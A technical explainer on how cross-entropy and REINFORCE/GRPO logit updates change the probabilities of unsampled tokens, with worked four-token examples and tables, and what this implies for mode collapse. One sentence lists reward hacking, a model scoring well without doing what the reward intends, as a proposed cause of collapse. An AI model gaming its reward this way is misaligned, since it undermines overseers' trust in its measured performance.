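# How cross-entropy and policy-gradient updates change the probabilities of unsampled tokens, and what this means for mode collapse

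## Background: next-token probabilities, the two training rules, and mode collapse

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program uses these probabilities to draw the next token. Training adjusts the probabilities, mostly by one of two rules. Cross-entropy training raises the probability of a token that appears in example text. Policy-gradient training, whose simplest form is REINFORCE, raises or lowers the probability of a token that the model produced, depending on a reward.

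Under both rules, each update uses one token at each position, which this report calls the sampled token even when it comes from a dataset. The update also changes the probabilities of all the other tokens at that position, called the unsampled tokens. How those probabilities change matters for mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few possibilities when others are as good or were in the data.

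### From logits to probabilities

A language model does not compute probabilities directly. For each token c it computes a logit z_c, an unnormalised score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If only the first logit changes, rising to 3, the probabilities become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The second and third tokens each lose more than half their probability, although their logits did not change, because the denominator they share with the first token has grown.

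In this example, the probabilities of the other two tokens shrink by the same factor. A training step changes all the logits at once, by different amounts, so these factors can differ. When the sampled token gains probability, the unsampled tokens must lose probability as a group, but an individual unsampled token can still gain.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

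### The two training rules

Cross-entropy training uses existing text. Pretraining uses a very large body of documents, much of it from the web, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a smaller set of chosen example answers. If the text has token u at some position, the loss there is −log p_u, where p_u is the probability the model gave u. This loss is zero when p_u is 1 and grows without limit as p_u approaches 0. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so minimising the summed loss maximises the probability of the training text, which is why the procedure is also called maximum likelihood.

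REINFORCE needs no example answer, only a way of scoring what the model produces. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it for networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial, every parameter changes by

learning rate × (r − b) × gradient of the log-probability of the output

where r is the reward and b is a baseline, a reference level that must not depend on the output just drawn. The name abbreviates these factors: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that the average of these changes never points away from higher expected reward, and that with one learning rate for all parameters it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

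The difference r − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the output was than the model's usual output in the same situation. A common baseline is the average reward, which makes the advantage positive for outputs that score above average and negative for those below.

With language models, the reward usually applies to a whole answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), fine-tuning updates the model token by token towards specific text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts whole responses and also gives the model negative feedback about responses to avoid. The reward may come from a model that predicts human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result.

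Much recent work on reasoning models uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then takes policy-gradient steps, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the answer was sampled.

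### The logit update that both rules share

Both rules depend on the gradient of log p_u. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_u = z_u − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

We differentiate log p_u = z_u − log Σ_b exp(z_b) with respect to the logit z_v of each token v. The first term contributes 1 if v is the sampled token u and 0 otherwise. The second contributes −exp(z_v) / Σ_b exp(z_b), which is −p_v. So the derivative is 1 − p_u for the sampled token and −p_v for each unsampled token. The gradient over the whole vocabulary is e_u − p, where p is the list of all the probabilities and e_u is a list of the same length with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere.

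A step of size η with weight w then changes the logits by

Δz = ηw(e_u − p)

For cross-entropy, w = 1, and for REINFORCE, w is the reward or the advantage. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives the policy-gradient step in this vector form, and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the logit gradients for fine-tuning and for PPO, the clipped policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. PPO's gradient has one extra factor, the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. This ratio is 1 on the first step after sampling and moves away from 1 as training reuses the batch. For GRPO, *STARE* (2026) proves that the logit step follows the same direction, advantage times (e_u − p), as long as clipping is inactive.

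The formula does not depend on whether the token u came from a dataset or from the model's own sampling. For the same token in the same context, with a reward of 1, cross-entropy changes each logit by the same amount as REINFORCE does.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) points out that the logit changes sum to zero. With a positive weight, the sampled token's logit rises and the unsampled logits fall by the same total amount. Each unsampled logit changes in proportion to its token's probability, so an unsampled token at 0.5 has its logit lowered fifty times as much as one at 0.01. With a negative weight, the sampled token's logit falls and the unsampled logits rise, with the largest increase going to the most probable unsampled token.

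Training changes a network's parameters, which in turn change the logits. This derivation simplifies the process by treating the logits as if training changed them directly. Li separates the two steps with the chain rule, which gives the gradient for the parameters as e_u − p multiplied by a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter. The formula therefore gives the change that the training rule would make at one position if it acted on the logits directly. How closely the actual change matches this depends on the network's architecture and on what else the same parameters do.

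### Where the two rules part

Cross-entropy training takes each token from a fixed text, regardless of what the model would have written. This makes it off-policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model's current probabilities. REINFORCE is on-policy, so the token must be sampled from the current model. The two losses look nearly alike in code, since a policy-gradient loss is the negative log-probability multiplied by a weight. But OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up course, warns against interpreting them the same way. A policy-gradient loss has the right gradient only for data from the current model, and lowering it on an old batch does not guarantee more reward.

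The source of the token also determines how often training raises an unlikely token's logit. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward of 1, while every other token earns 0. Cross-entropy raises the correct token's logit each time the text comes up. REINFORCE without a baseline raises it only when the model samples that token, about once in 100 attempts. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the relation exact by rewriting cross-entropy as an on-policy rule. To reproduce cross-entropy's average step, the reward must be 1/p_u for sampling the data token, which is 100 here, and 0 for any other token. Ordinary rewards don't correct for rarity in this way, so REINFORCE mainly reinforces what the model already tends to produce.

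The two rules also use different weights. In plain cross-entropy the weight is always 1, so the sampled token's logit never falls. In policy gradient the weight is the advantage, which can be positive or negative and varies in size. If one of four GRPO answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each token in the right answer has a weight of about 1.73 and each token in the wrong ones about −0.58. The negative weights come from subtracting the baseline, since none of the rewards is below zero.

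A baseline can reverse the sign of a step and still leave the method sound, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. When the model draws u from its own probabilities p, the average of e_u is p, so e_u − p averages to zero. As OpenAI explains, a baseline usually reduces the random variation around the average update. But a training run consists of individual updates on limited samples, and a baseline can turn a small push up into a push down, which also reverses the change in the unsampled logits.

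Finally, the two rules stop changing the model under different conditions. If a context always has the same continuation in the data, cross-entropy keeps raising that token's probability in steps that shrink to zero only as p_u approaches 1. If the data contain several continuations, individual steps continue but cancel on average once the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Policy-gradient steps can stop much earlier, because the weight itself can be zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large reinforcement-learning system for reasoning, notes that when all the answers in a GRPO group are correct and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. This happens whether the answers are varied or identical, so the rule does not reward the model for continuing to produce a second good solution. When the weight is negative, the factor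 1 − p_u grows towards 1 as p_u falls towards 0, so each further penalty moves the sampled token's logit by nearly the full ηw. These updates taper off mainly because the model samples the penalised token less and less often.

### Mode collapse and how to measure it

Researchers use "mode collapse" in slightly different senses. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, define it as a generative model's tendency to overfit to a small set of samples during training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) treats a model as having lost diversity if its outputs are more uniform than those of its base model, the version before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This comparison is easier to apply, but it also counts some harmless changes, such as the loss of wrong answers. This report therefore uses "mode collapse" only when the lost alternatives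 were as good as those that remained or were in the data.

Collapse can occur at a single token position, where the dominant token (the most probable one, also called the mode) takes nearly all the probability. The usual measure of spread at a position is entropy:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier example have an entropy of 0.83, while 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 have an entropy of 0.52. Low entropy alone does not establish collapse, because a good model should also have very low entropy after "the capital of France is".

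Whole answers can also collapse while the token probabilities at each position stay fairly spread out. In Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse example, current models from several developers often respond to a bare request for a story by writing about a lighthouse and its keeper, frequently named Elias, in different sentences each time. Entropy over exact wordings can hide this repetition. A 500-token story with an average entropy of 0.5 per position has a total entropy of 250, so two draws will almost never match word for word, even if every draw tells the same story.

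Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the two levels by treating an answer as the result of two choices, a meaning m and then a wording:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_m R(m | prompt) × Q(answer | prompt, m)

R is the distribution over meanings, and Q is the distribution over wordings for a given meaning. R can shrink to a single meaning while Q still covers many wordings, which they call semantic mode collapse. They detect it by having another language model label each story's features, such as location, genre and main character, and then computing the entropy of the labels.

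They attribute this kind of collapse to fine-tuning data with a narrow range of meanings, which training with cross-entropy then reproduces. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including training on machine-written text and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The logit update is therefore one of several possible causes, and observing the collapse is not enough to tell which of them produced it.

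For problems with checkable answers, a common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, Wu and colleagues sample m answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 2 correct answers among 128, pass@1 is under 2% but pass@64 is about 75%. Unlike average accuracy, pass@k is sensitive to concentration. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for model A and still 50% for model B.

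## One update on a four-token vocabulary

The logit formula gives changes in scores, but sampling depends on probabilities, so this example converts one to the other. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and at some position gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, making A the dominant token. Training updates the logits directly, taking one step of size η = 0.1 on one of the tokens with a weight w of +1 or −1.

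If the step uses D with w = +1, the formula Δz = ηw(e_u − p) raises D's logit by 0.095 and lowers the logits of A, B and C by 0.050, 0.030 and 0.015. Of these three unsampled tokens, only A loses probability, while B and C gain a little even though their logits fall.

### From logit changes to probability changes

The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. When the logits change slightly, the second part changes by the average logit change, an average that counts each token in proportion to its probability. To first order in η,

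Δlog p_c = Δz_c − Σ_b p_b Δz_b

A token therefore gains probability when its logit change is above the average, even if that change is negative. For the update on D, the average change is −0.0315. B's logit changes by −0.030, which is slightly above the average, so B gains probability.

In general the average logit change is ηw(p_u − S), where

S = Σ_b p_b²

Li calls S the collision probability, because it is the chance that two independent draws from the model agree. It ranges from 1/n, when n tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. In the example, S = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. Putting the logit formula into the equation above gives one result for the sampled token u and another for each unsampled token c:

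Δlog p_u = ηw(1 − 2p_u + S)

Δlog p_c = ηw(τ − p_c), where τ = S − p_u

Multiplying either result by the token's own probability gives the change in the probability itself. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for GRPO-style training. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for on-policy distillation, where the weight compares a teacher model's probability for the sampled token with the student's, and calls the threshold τ the "watershed". The derivation is not specific to language, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the same logit step for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward.

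The table gives the first-order change in each probability for all eight possible updates.

| Sampled token | τ | w | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.135 | +1 | +0.01825 | −0.01305 | −0.00428 | −0.00093 |
| B | 0.065 | +1 | −0.02175 | +0.02295 | −0.00128 | +0.00008 |
| C | 0.215 | +1 | −0.01425 | −0.00255 | +0.01598 | +0.00083 |
| D | 0.315 | +1 | −0.00925 | +0.00045 | +0.00248 | +0.00633 |
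| A | −0.135 | −1 | −0.01825 | +0.01305 | +0.00428 | +0.00093 |
| B | 0.065 | −1 | +0.02175 | −0.02295 | +0.00128 | −0.00008 |
| C | 0.215 | −1 | +0.01425 | +0.00255 | −0.01598 | −0.00083 |
| D | 0.315 | −1 | +0.00925 | −0.00045 | −0.00248 | −0.00633 |

Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding. The figures are approximate and least accurate for tokens close to the threshold. Recomputing the softmax exactly for the positive update on D gives changes of −0.00942, +0.00029, +0.00242 and +0.00671, so B's gain is a third smaller than in the table. With η = 1, B would fall to 0.284, but steps in language-model training are usually far smaller. Zhang and colleagues also compared the formula with exact single updates on randomly generated distributions over 100 tokens, and its predictions closely matched the measured changes.

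### How far the sampled token moves

The factor 1 − 2p_u + S equals (1 − p_u)² plus the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. It is therefore positive, and the sampled token always moves in the direction of the weight. Li arrives at the same expression by measuring the size of the whole logit step, whose length is

η|w| √(1 − 2p_u + S)

The step has length 0.060 for an update on A and 0.112 for an update on D. The longest possible step is about 1.41η|w|, which occurs when the sampled token is very unlikely and another token has nearly all the probability.

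An unlikely token gains more in proportion to its own probability than a likely one. D's probability grows by about 12.7% and A's by 3.7%. But D starts with so little probability that its absolute gain is the smallest of the four, while B's is the largest. Zhang and colleagues bound the absolute change between η|w|p_u(1 − p_u)² and twice that amount, so it is small for both very unlikely and very likely tokens.

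When a token already has nearly all the probability, an update on it changes that probability very little, which matters for mode collapse. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with one where N tokens share the probability equally. If the dominant token has probability 1 − ε, an update on it changes its probability by roughly ηwε². In the equal case, an update on one of the N tokens changes its probability by ηw(1/N)(1 − 1/N). With ε = 0.01 and N = 4, the changes are about 0.0001ηw and 0.1875ηw, so the second is nearly two thousand times larger. The paper uses this comparison to argue for fine-tuning a model on several solutions to each problem before reinforcement learning, so that training starts with probability spread over several tokens. But the change is also small for penalties,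 so once a model is nearly certain of a token, a single penalty on it does very little to restore the alternatives.

### Which way the unsampled tokens move

If an unsampled token's probability is above the threshold τ, it falls when the weight is positive and rises when the weight is negative. The opposite happens below τ. When D is the sampled token, τ is 0.315, so an update with positive weight lowers A, which is above the threshold, and raises B, which is just below it at 0.30. When A is the sampled token, τ is negative, so every other token is above it and loses probability if the weight is positive.

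For the dominant token, no calculation of the threshold is necessary. Let p_max be its probability. Since no token has a probability above p_max,

S = Σ_b p_b² ≤ p_max Σ_b p_b = p_max

If the update uses a token u other than the dominant one, then τ = S − p_u ≤ p_max − p_u, which is less than p_max because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The dominant token is therefore always above the threshold and moves against the weight. If the update uses the dominant token, then p_u = p_max, so τ is zero or negative, and every other token is above it and moves against the weight. Zhang and colleagues prove both results.

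The table shows what happens when the dominant token, A, is wrong. Any reward for B, C or D takes probability from A, but any penalty on one of them gives probability to A. This happens whether or not A is better than the penalized token, because the formula does not include the quality of unsampled tokens.

A penalty on D raises the logits of A, B and C, but B and C still lose probability because their logits rise by less than the average. A gains 0.00925 in probability, more than the 0.00633 that D loses. This is an example of the squeezing effect, in which penalties on unlikely tokens shift probability to the dominant one. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the penalised token is not the top-ranked one, the top-ranked token receives the largest logit increase. The threshold formula shows that it may also be the only token whose probability increases.

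Peng and colleagues also note that a penalty on the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution. In the table, the penalty on A raises B, C and D, but B receives 72% of the probability that A loses, compared with the 60% it would get if the three tokens shared it in proportion to their probabilities. RRV and colleagues similarly note that when several tokens dominate a position, a penalty on one of them moves probability mostly to the others. For example, if two tokens each have probability 0.45 and ten each have 0.01, a penalty on one of the leading tokens sends nearly 98% of the probability it loses to the other. RRV and colleagues regard this as useful because the leading tokens may begin different valid ways of solving a problem. It is useful only if the remaining leading tokens are good.

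Tokens other than the dominant one can have a probability above S. YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least S and a valley if it is lower. With probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, S is 0.391, so the second token is a peak. An update on it lowers both of the other probabilities if the weight is positive and raises both if the weight is negative. When the sampled token is a valley, the threshold is positive, but there may be no unsampled token below it. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, rewarding the least likely token lowers both of the others, because they are above the threshold of 0.18.

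### A long tail of unlikely tokens

A four-token example understates how much the unsampled tokens can matter. Modern vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens, and Peng and colleagues observe that only a few have a non-negligible probability at a given position, so most are far below any positive threshold.

Suppose one token has probability 0.95 and fifty others have 0.001 each, so S is about 0.903. If a positive update with η = 0.1 samples one of the fifty, the threshold is about 0.902 and the dominant token loses 0.0046. The sampled token gains only 0.0002. The other 49 unlikely tokens gain 0.0044 in total, although each gains a little under half as much as the sampled token. As YSS and colleagues point out, reinforcing an unlikely token can broaden the distribution instead of sharpening it around that token.

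Penalising the same unlikely token reverses the sign of every change. The sampled token loses 0.0002, the other unlikely tokens together lose 0.0044, and the dominant token gains 0.0046, about 24 times what the sampled token loses. So penalising one bad token can remove far more probability from other tokens, including good ones, than from the bad token itself.

### What happens to the ratios between unsampled tokens

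The threshold formula holds to first order. The ratio between two unsampled tokens c and d follows an exact law, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator and it cancels:

log(p'_c / p'_d) = log(p_c / p_d) − ηw(p_c − p_d)

Here p' is the probability after the update. If c is the more probable of the two, a positive update brings the ratio closer to 1 (as long as the step is not very large) and a negative update moves it further away. In the example, B is twice as probable as C. A positive update on D reduces their ratio from 2 to 1.970, and a negative one increases it to 2.030. An update on A has the same effect on this ratio, since the sampled token's probability does not appear in the law.

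Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, use the exact form of the update to study negative steps. They set the sampled token aside, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and ask how the entropy of this smaller distribution changes as the penalty grows. With β = η|w|, a penalty multiplies each unsampled probability by exp(βp_c) before rescaling. More probable tokens get a larger multiplier. The derivative of the entropy with respect to β is

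−Cov(log p_c, p_c) − β Var(p_c)

where the covariance and variance use the rescaled probabilities after the update, while p_c is the token's probability before it. The covariance cannot be negative, because log p_c rises with p_c, and a variance cannot be negative either. The entropy of the unsampled tokens therefore never rises under a negative update. It stays the same only if they all had equal probabilities to begin with. Yeo and colleagues take this as a reason to apply weaker penalties at positions where the model is uncertain and still has several alternatives.

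Reversing the sign gives the corresponding result for positive updates. The multiplier becomes exp(−ηwp_c), and the derivative of the entropy with respect to ηw becomes

Cov(log p_c, p_c) − ηw Var(p_c)

This equals the covariance between log p_c − ηwp_c and p_c. If ηw is at most 1, the first quantity increases with p_c over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the entropy of the unsampled tokens cannot fall. A much larger step could overshoot. In the example, a positive update on D with ηw above about 2.55 would make A less probable than B.

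The entropy of A, B and C, after rescaling, is 0.993. At the ordinary step size, a positive update on D raises it slightly, to 0.999, and a negative update lowers it slightly, to 0.987.

Entropy over the whole vocabulary can move in the opposite direction from entropy among the unsampled tokens, because it also depends on the sampled token's probability. A positive update on A, the dominant token, makes the probabilities of B, C and D more equal, and their rescaled entropy rises from 0.898 to 0.903. But the update also moves probability from all three to A, and the entropy of the full distribution falls from 1.142 to 1.127. The collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, rises from 0.365 to 0.375.

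### Rules that rescale the other tokens proportionally

The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes only the total that the unsampled tokens gain or lose. Other learning rules divide that total differently, so the requirement alone doesn't explain these side effects.

One such rule is linear reward-inaction, an older method from the theory of learning automata. After a reward, it moves the chosen option's probability some fraction of the way towards 1 and multiplies every other probability by the same factor, so the ratios between unchosen options stay the same. Without a reward, it changes nothing.

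The natural policy gradient has the same property. It adjusts the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step is measured by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the parameters. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that for softmax, the update adds η(r − b)/p_u to the sampled token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, apart from a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The other tokens' probabilities then shrink or grow by the same factor, as in the earlier example where only the first of three logits changed.

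To raise D's probability by 0.00633, proportional rescaling takes 0.00333 from A, 0.00200 from B and 0.00100 from C. The ordinary gradient takes 0.00925 from A, and B and C gain. When the update lowers D instead, proportional rescaling divides the lost probability among all three other tokens, whereas the ordinary gradient gives it to A and also takes probability from B and C. The squeeze in the table therefore comes from taking plain gradient steps on softmax logits, since a token's probability can be lowered without it.

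Dividing by p_u makes the natural-gradient step very large when the sampled token is unlikely. With η = 0.1 and an advantage of 1, one update on D adds 2 to its logit and raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues show that training with this rule can still settle on an inferior choice, so keeping the ratios among the unsampled tokens' probabilities fixed during each update does not rule out collapse.

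### How unlikely the sampled token tends to be

The threshold S − p_u depends on which token the update uses, and here cross-entropy and REINFORCE differ. When the model draws the token itself, token b comes up with probability p_b, so the average probability of the sampled token is

Σ_b p_b × p_b = S

The average threshold is therefore exactly zero. In the example, the model draws A half the time, with a threshold of −0.135, and draws D one time in twenty, with a threshold of 0.315. Infrequent draws produce the large positive thresholds, and the more frequent negative thresholds balance them. YSS and colleagues counted peaks and valleys among the tokens that three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sampled on mathematics problems. Valleys were much less common and came from positions with substantially higher entropy.

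Cross-entropy has no such balance. If the text contains token b with frequency q_b, the average threshold is

S − Σ_b q_b p_b

This is zero if the frequencies match the model's probabilities. At the start of training, the threshold is 0.315 for every example if the text always has D, and −0.135 if it always has A. The data determine the sign, and they can repeatedly include a token that the model would almost never produce.

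The threshold τ is always less than S, so it can be large only when the distribution is concentrated, which makes S large. The sampled token also has to be unlikely. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning data often meets both conditions. The paper plots the model's probability for each token against the entropy at that position, for fine-tuning data and for text the model generated. The generated tokens were either likely or came from high-entropy positions. The fine-tuning data also had a cluster of unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions, which Diao and colleagues call "confident conflicts". In their example, a model gives "ball" a high probability, but the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

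Li's paper gives the inequality S ≥ exp(−H), where H is the entropy. At a position with an entropy of 0.2, S is at least 0.819, so a data token with probability 0.01 has a threshold of at least 0.809. Almost all the probability is then on tokens that fall, and nearly all the rest of the vocabulary rises slightly with the sampled token.

These updates are also nearly as long as possible in logit space. To test whether they do harm, Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. The model then lost much less of its general ability during fine-tuning. This is evidence that such tokens do disproportionate damage to the model's existing abilities, but the experiment measured accuracy on general benchmarks, not output diversity.

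Measurements in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) agree with the formula for the sampled token. The paper compared token probabilities on the training set before and after several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens and barely raised those of the most likely ones. Many of the least likely tokens were function words and punctuation marks. The paper's alternative method, DFT, weights the loss by the model's predicted probability. It strongly raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others, and reinforcement-learning methods did the same to a lesser degree. The formula suggests why this weighting matters. With a weight of 1, an update on D raises log p_D by more than an update on A raises log p_A. If the weight is p_u instead, the increase is only 0.006 for D and 0.018 for A.

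### The same row under cross-entropy and REINFORCE

Cross-entropy and REINFORCE with a reward of 1 share a row of the table because they take the same step on the same token, so they change the other tokens' probabilities by the same amounts. An update on A lowers D's probability by 0.00093 under either rule, even if D is an equally good continuation. Any difference in mode collapse between the two rules must therefore come from which tokens the updates use, how often, and with what weights.

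Suppose instead that D is the only right answer and earns a reward of 1, while every other token earns 0. Without a baseline, REINFORCE updates the model only when it samples D, which happens on one draw in twenty. With the average reward of 0.05 as a baseline, D has a weight of 0.95 and the wrong tokens have a weight of −0.05, so every draw produces an update. A single update can move probability from the right token to a wrong one. For example, sampling C raises the probability of A by 0.0007 and lowers that of D by 0.00004. On average, D still gains 0.0003 per draw, the same as without the baseline and a twentieth of its gain from one cross-entropy step on D.

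Some of the directions in the table reverse as training continues. One positive update on D raises B from 0.3000 to 0.3003, but a second identical update lowers it to 0.3001, because D's growth has reduced both S and the threshold. C rises for longer, but also starts to fall once D has gained enough probability.

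## Repeated updates on average: matching data versus maximising reward

Over many updates, the average step matters more than any single step. This average weights the step for each possible token by how often that token comes up. Cross-entropy and REINFORCE take their tokens from different sources, so they have different fixed points, the probabilities at which the average step is zero.

### The average step under each rule

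Suppose the training text has token b at some position with frequency q_b. Each occurrence adds η(e_b − p) to the logits, so the average step is

η Σ_b q_b (e_b − p) = η(q − p)

A token's logit rises if the token is more common in the data than in the model's output, and falls if it is less common. The step is zero when p = q. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe the same fact at the level of the loss. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model,

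KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_b q_b log(q_b / p_b)

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Under REINFORCE, the token comes from p and the weight is its reward, so the average change in token c's logit is

η(p_c r_c − p_c Σ_b p_b r_b) = ηp_c(r_c − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the model's current probabilities. The step is zero only when every token that has any probability earns the same reward.

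In the four-token example, suppose that A and B are equally good continuations and that C and D are wrong. The data have A half the time and B half the time. The reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C or D, so r̄ is 0.8. With η = 0.1, the average steps are:

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy: logit | Cross-entropy: probability | REINFORCE: logit | REINFORCE: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
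| A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.00175 | +0.010 | +0.00260 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.020 | +0.00495 | +0.006 | +0.00036 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.015 | −0.00278 | −0.012 | −0.00252 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.005 | −0.00043 | −0.004 | −0.00044 |

Both rules take probability from C and D. Cross-entropy gives all of it to B, along with a little from A, because B is the only token the model underproduces. REINFORCE gives A nearly nine-tenths of the probability from C and D. The two good tokens have the same advantage, 0.2, but the model samples A more often, so A's logit increases more.

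If cross-entropy training continues, A and B approach 0.5 each because they are equally common in the data. The logarithm of their ratio halves in about 17 average steps, which takes the ratio from 1.67 to 1.29. If the text had A 99% of the time, the same rule would concentrate the model's probability on A.

REINFORCE has no such target. Once C and D have zero probability, a model that always picks A earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that splits evenly between A and B. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the same point about whole answers that a program marks right or wrong. Every distribution over right answers gets the maximum score, so the objective does not distinguish a varied distribution from a repetitive one.

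If one answer scores strictly higher than all others, the optimal policy always produces that answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this problem distribution collapse and argues that it arises even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because people would still not want a language model to produce only its single best text.

### Equally good outcomes: does the more common one always win?

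A flat objective permits collapse without requiring it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim, that maximising average reward makes collapse inevitable even among outcomes with equal rewards. They treat each final outcome, such as a complete answer, as one option with its own logit, and study the average update in the limit of very small steps. Time t is then the number of updates multiplied by η. For any two outcomes i and j, they derive

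d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i = r_i − r̄ is the advantage of outcome i. This follows directly from the average step, since the logarithm of a probability ratio is the difference between two logits.

Sinha and colleagues infer a feedback loop from the formula, in which an outcome with a slightly larger product of probability and advantage gains probability relative to the others, which increases the product further. They conclude that the probability ratio grows exponentially and that the leading outcome ends with all the probability.

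The formula is correct, but the inference is valid only if the advantages stay fixed as the probabilities change, and they don't. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change, however unequal they are. The probabilities of two good outcomes can only diverge while the model still produces something worse.

Take two good outcomes with reward 1 and probabilities p_1 and p_2, and one bad outcome with reward 0 and probability b. The average reward is 1 − b, so each good outcome has an advantage of b, and the formula becomes

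d/dt log(p_1 / p_2) = b(p_1 − p_2)

The more common outcome does pull ahead, but only at a rate proportional to b, and training is reducing b at the same time. The bad outcome's logit changes at the rate −b(1 − b). Subtracting the probability-weighted average of all three logit changes gives

d/dt log b = −b[(1 − b)² + p_1² + p_2²]

When b is small, the expression in square brackets lies between 1.5 and 2, so 1/b grows at a nearly constant rate and b falls like 1/t. The log-ratio of the two good outcomes grows at a rate that also falls like 1/t, so the log-ratio grows only like log t. Late in training, when one good outcome dominates, the ratio itself grows roughly like the square root of t.

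Each good outcome's logit rises at the rate p_i b, so exp(−z_i) falls at the rate b / Σ_c exp(z_c), which is the same for both. The difference exp(−z_1) − exp(−z_2) therefore never changes, which lets us follow the whole path. In the table, the good outcomes start at 0.50 and 0.30, the two wrong tokens are merged into one bad outcome at 0.20, and η is again 0.1.

| Ratio of the good outcomes | p_1 | p_2 | b | Average updates, approximately |
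|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.304 | 0.087 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.020 | 320 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.166 | 0.005 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.0009 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000007 | 700,000 |

The larger outcome eventually takes nearly all the probability, so the conclusion of Sinha and colleagues holds here in the limit. But each tenfold increase in the ratio eventually takes about a hundred times as many updates as the one before. The early drift matters more in practice. By the time the error rate has fallen from 20% to 2%, the ratio has risen from 1.67 to 3, and the second outcome has lost nearly a fifth of its probability even though it is always correct. The number of real training steps this takes depends on how far each step moves the logits.

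Growth is also slower than exponential when the rewards differ. With two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, the ratio R of the better outcome's probability to the worse one's grows at the rate 2ΔR²/(1 + R)². This rate is always below 2Δ, so R grows no faster than linearly.

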